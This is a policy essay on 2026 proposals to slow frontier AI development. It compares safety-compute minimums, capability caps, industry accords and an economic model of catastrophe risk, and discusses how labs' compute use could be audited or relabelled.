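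The AI Futures Project would close off that second route. Gan describes its 2026 proposals as minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which model a lab may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. If neither customers nor safety can fall below a minimum, capability research has to shrink. The group is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and its larger plan is for the United States and China to pause frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the group's ideas for acting in America first. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. They call the ideas tentative and say they developed them in less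 than a week.

Dean and Larsen approach the problem from the other side and would cap capability research. An independent auditor would verify the labs' published statements of compute use. Two sample statements illustrate the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
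| Misuse filters | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, though safety research still nearly triples. The cap doesn't require that increase, so a lab could give all the freed compute to customers. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

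### Buying time

The employees behind the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for much less. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. The letter mentions buying time for security measures and stronger oversight (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It doesn't propose a slowdown now or give a figure for safety research.

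Others tried to turn the letter into policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A lab that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing models. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, such as better technology for verifying agreements.

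Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei hopes labs would spend the time gained on alignment, but none of the steps requires them to.

The November sequel contains more enforceable requirements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements of the legislation Amodei wants: risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests, with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

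The waiting period could affect safety research more directly than the rest of the plan. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days but exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a law required a 90-day wait with the same exemption, and a lab finished a new model every six months, safety researchers would have the lab's best model to themselves for about half the year. Capability researchers would still have the previous model, so their work would slow rather than stop. The exemption would also give the lab a new reason to describe its work as safety research.

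### What the other leaders agreed to

In September 2026 the heads of rival labs endorsed Amodei's aim but few of his specific measures. Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express, and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a finished model doesn't help safety research unless the lab also moves people or chips to it. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support and that President Trump rejected a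 slowdown.

On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor would also assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

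The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed, and doesn't reserve any compute for safety research. A lab could meet all four requirements whether its safety share was 2 percent or 20 percent.

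### The charge of regulatory capture

Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the video startup Argil, criticised Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. In Freedom Bunker's summary of his argument, only frontier labs can afford the lawyers that such rules require, so those labs would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

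Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to the source of the proposal than to the regulation. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies do. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf also doesn't think the industry should set its own pace.

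Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and replied that the company has tried to put prudence before profit. In November he pointed to the revenue and commercial lead it had given up. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let a federal law override stricter state laws. This position is better evidence against the accusation, because a company trying to protect itself would normally welcome a single federal rule that it had helped to write. However, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken state bills, which would support the accusation.

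Amodei may be sincere about a slowdown that would also suit Anthropic, since he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A minimum safety share would help incumbents less obviously, since they would have to meet it too, but much would depend on how safety research was defined. If the largest labs wrote the definition, they could count work they already do for their products.

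Some critics think the proposals would restrain the labs too little. Safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### What ten points of compute would buy

None of these proposals explains how large the safety share should be or who should pay for it. Gan works this out for a single lab whose regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe without costing customers too much. His scenario covers 18 months, which he calls the takeoff period, and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts.

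The pace of capability research in the model is

pace = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

Here *F* is the current level of capability, and *φ*(*F*) rises with *F* because better models do research faster. *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share used for capability research. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly research responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute.

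If the reference lab moves ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, *x* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The pace of capability research is then √(0.4/0.5), or 0.89, times what it would have been at the same capability and date, so a fifth less compute slows the research by only about a tenth. The lab reaches the endpoint after 19.3 months. The delay is less than six weeks, partly because the lab's total compute keeps growing.

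Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. Only half of this learning depends on dedicated compute, and the rate of that half grows with the square root of safety's share, so raising the share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning overall by 37 percent. A year of learning cuts later danger to 36 percent of what it would have been at the old rate, and to 24 percent at the new rate.

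The same ten points could come from customers instead. Gan's equations give these results:

| | Reference lab | Ten points from capability research | Ten points from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, safety and customer shares | 50, 5, 45 | 40, 15, 45 | 50, 15, 35 |
| Pace of capability research | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 19.3 months | 18 months |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
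| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 53% | 57% |

Slowing capability research reduces the risk further because knowledge has more time to build up before the lab reaches each dangerous level. The lab also spends longer at each level, which partly offsets this benefit because a model in use can go wrong in any month. If safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and taking the compute from customers would reduce the risk more.

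### Who should pay

Slowing research lowers the risk, but it also means customers get better models later. They may also have to wait longer for more computing power, since a lab that has reached the endpoint no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers.

How much that delay matters depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. If they can use all of them, their share jumps to 95 percent at the endpoint, and each month of delay postpones that increase. If they can't use more than the 45 percent they had at the start, perhaps because the lab built the hardware for training, delay doesn't postpone any increase.

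Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, at a point where safety already has about 15 percent. Another unit taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. If customers can use all the freed chips, they also lose 68 percent more in services when the unit comes from capability research, so taking compute from customers sacrifices less service for the same reduction in risk. If customers can't use any of those chips, they lose 6 percent less when the unit comes from capability research, which makes it the better source. The two sources sacrifice equal service for the same reduction in risk if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after the endpoint.

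That threshold changes considerably with the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, it should give up the compute for safety no matter how much customers could use, because losing one percentage point of the lab's compute slows it very little. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes compute for free users and the company's internal use, so capability research may take less than 64 percent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A regulator applying Gan's rule would have told OpenAI to slow capability research in 2024, but in 2025 would have needed to know how much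 compute customers could use.

The better source of chips also depends on how much loss the regulator lets customers bear. Gan's main case allows them to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the regulator allows a loss of more than about 30 percent, taking chips from capability research becomes less harmful even when customers can use every freed chip, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

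### From 75 percent to 51

Within the 11.5 percent limit, the best fixed share that takes compute only from customers gives safety research 14.8 percent of total compute and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Changing the share over time lowers the probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Under this schedule, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share in steps, returning to 5 percent when capability reaches the halfway mark, about 15 months in.

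Safety research is more valuable when done early because it protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less from it early on, when models are weaker and there is less compute to share out. A law that set one permanent minimum, such as a third of research budgets, would miss these advantages of starting early, but it might be easier to pass and enforce than a schedule tied to milestones that labs and regulators could dispute.

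The fall to 51 percent depends on the assumed starting risk of 75 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the same approach lowers the risk to 14 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treated those rules as a 12-month pause, which he admits makes safety research productive. He also assumed that the danger ends once the lab reaches the endpoint. In one test where the danger continues, a constant rule at the same cost to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

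The model has only one lab. In Gan's separate work on racing, rival labs with a larger safety share put more compute into capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. A minimum share would therefore work better alongside a limit on speed.

### How a lab could relabel its work

Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute, which is partly feasible. Researchers he cites have found that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But a safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same chips, software and model. They differ in what the researchers are trying to learn and what the lab does with the answer.

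Labs don't yet keep the records an audit would need. Anthropic told investors that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 percent estimate relied on staff labelling a week of work as best they could.

Suppose a law requires Calder to give 10 percent of its research compute to safety, and Calder now gives 5. It could reclassify some of its RLHF, which does make models less harmful. It could add an honesty test to a reasoning experiment and count the whole experiment as alignment research. It could also put its automated researcher under the head of alignment, arguing that the system will one day study alignment. Each label would be partly true, and Calder could reach 10 percent without reallocating any compute. If the law defined safety research broadly enough, Calder might not need to relabel anything.

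Dean and Larsen would make this harder by having labs log every job, including who ran it, on which chips, with which model and data, and for how many hours. An auditor could then ask why a supposed safety project used the data for the next product. A lab could also disguise compute used to improve its models as customer service by training on customers' conversations, so the sample statements list the compute behind those conversations separately. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown when labs have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent.

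If that means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, the error matters far more for a minimum than for a maximum. A lab under a 15 percent cap might actually use 21 percent for capability research. By Gan's equation, that research would be 18 percent faster than at 15 percent, but still little more than half as fast as at 66 percent, Dean and Larsen's starting point. A lab required to give safety research at least 10 percent might give it only 4 percent, so the same error could hide a shortfall of more than half the required share. A cap is therefore easier to enforce, although it leaves the lab free to neglect safety research.

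Classifying research correctly may matter more than knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers a regulator who has to fix the shares before learning which of 13 assumptions about safety research is true. When customers can use all the freed chips, the regulator's worst mistake adds 5.9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that added risk, but knowing whether safety research is unusually unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

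### Effects on the research mix

A minimum share leaves the choice of research to the lab, at least on paper. In practice the way the law defines and measures safety research would favour some kinds over others:

| Proposal | Sets a safety share | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues' third of budgets | Yes | None in particular |
| AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Yes | Work that the lab can show to outsiders |
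| Dean and Larsen's cap | Only indirectly | Work that doesn't improve capability |
| Employees' letter | No | None directly |
| Amodei's legislation | No | Risk assessment, evaluations and alignment of the next model |
| White House accord | No | Monitoring and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Gan's rule | Yes, changing over time | None, since the model treats all safety research alike |

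Requiring transparency would make an audit easier, because outsiders could read the research and judge whether it counts as safety research. The requirement would also discourage work that is dangerous to publish, such as research on how to defeat a model's safeguards. Under a tight cap with Dean and Larsen's strict definition, researchers would have a reason to drop work on better training methods and choose projects with no commercial use. Those projects include some of the work on model organisms and safety by design that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

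Amodei's thresholds and the accord's controls would work more like a safety framework, drawing research toward whatever the required tests measure. A lab's safety share might also rise if the tests were hard to pass, but nobody could predict by how much.

The unit used to set a minimum would also affect which kinds of safety research a lab does. A lab can triple its safety compute within weeks by reassigning chips, but tripling its experienced safety researchers would take longer. To meet a minimum set in compute, it would probably run larger experiments and more automated research, even if those weren't the best use of the chips. A minimum set in money would let it hire theorists instead.
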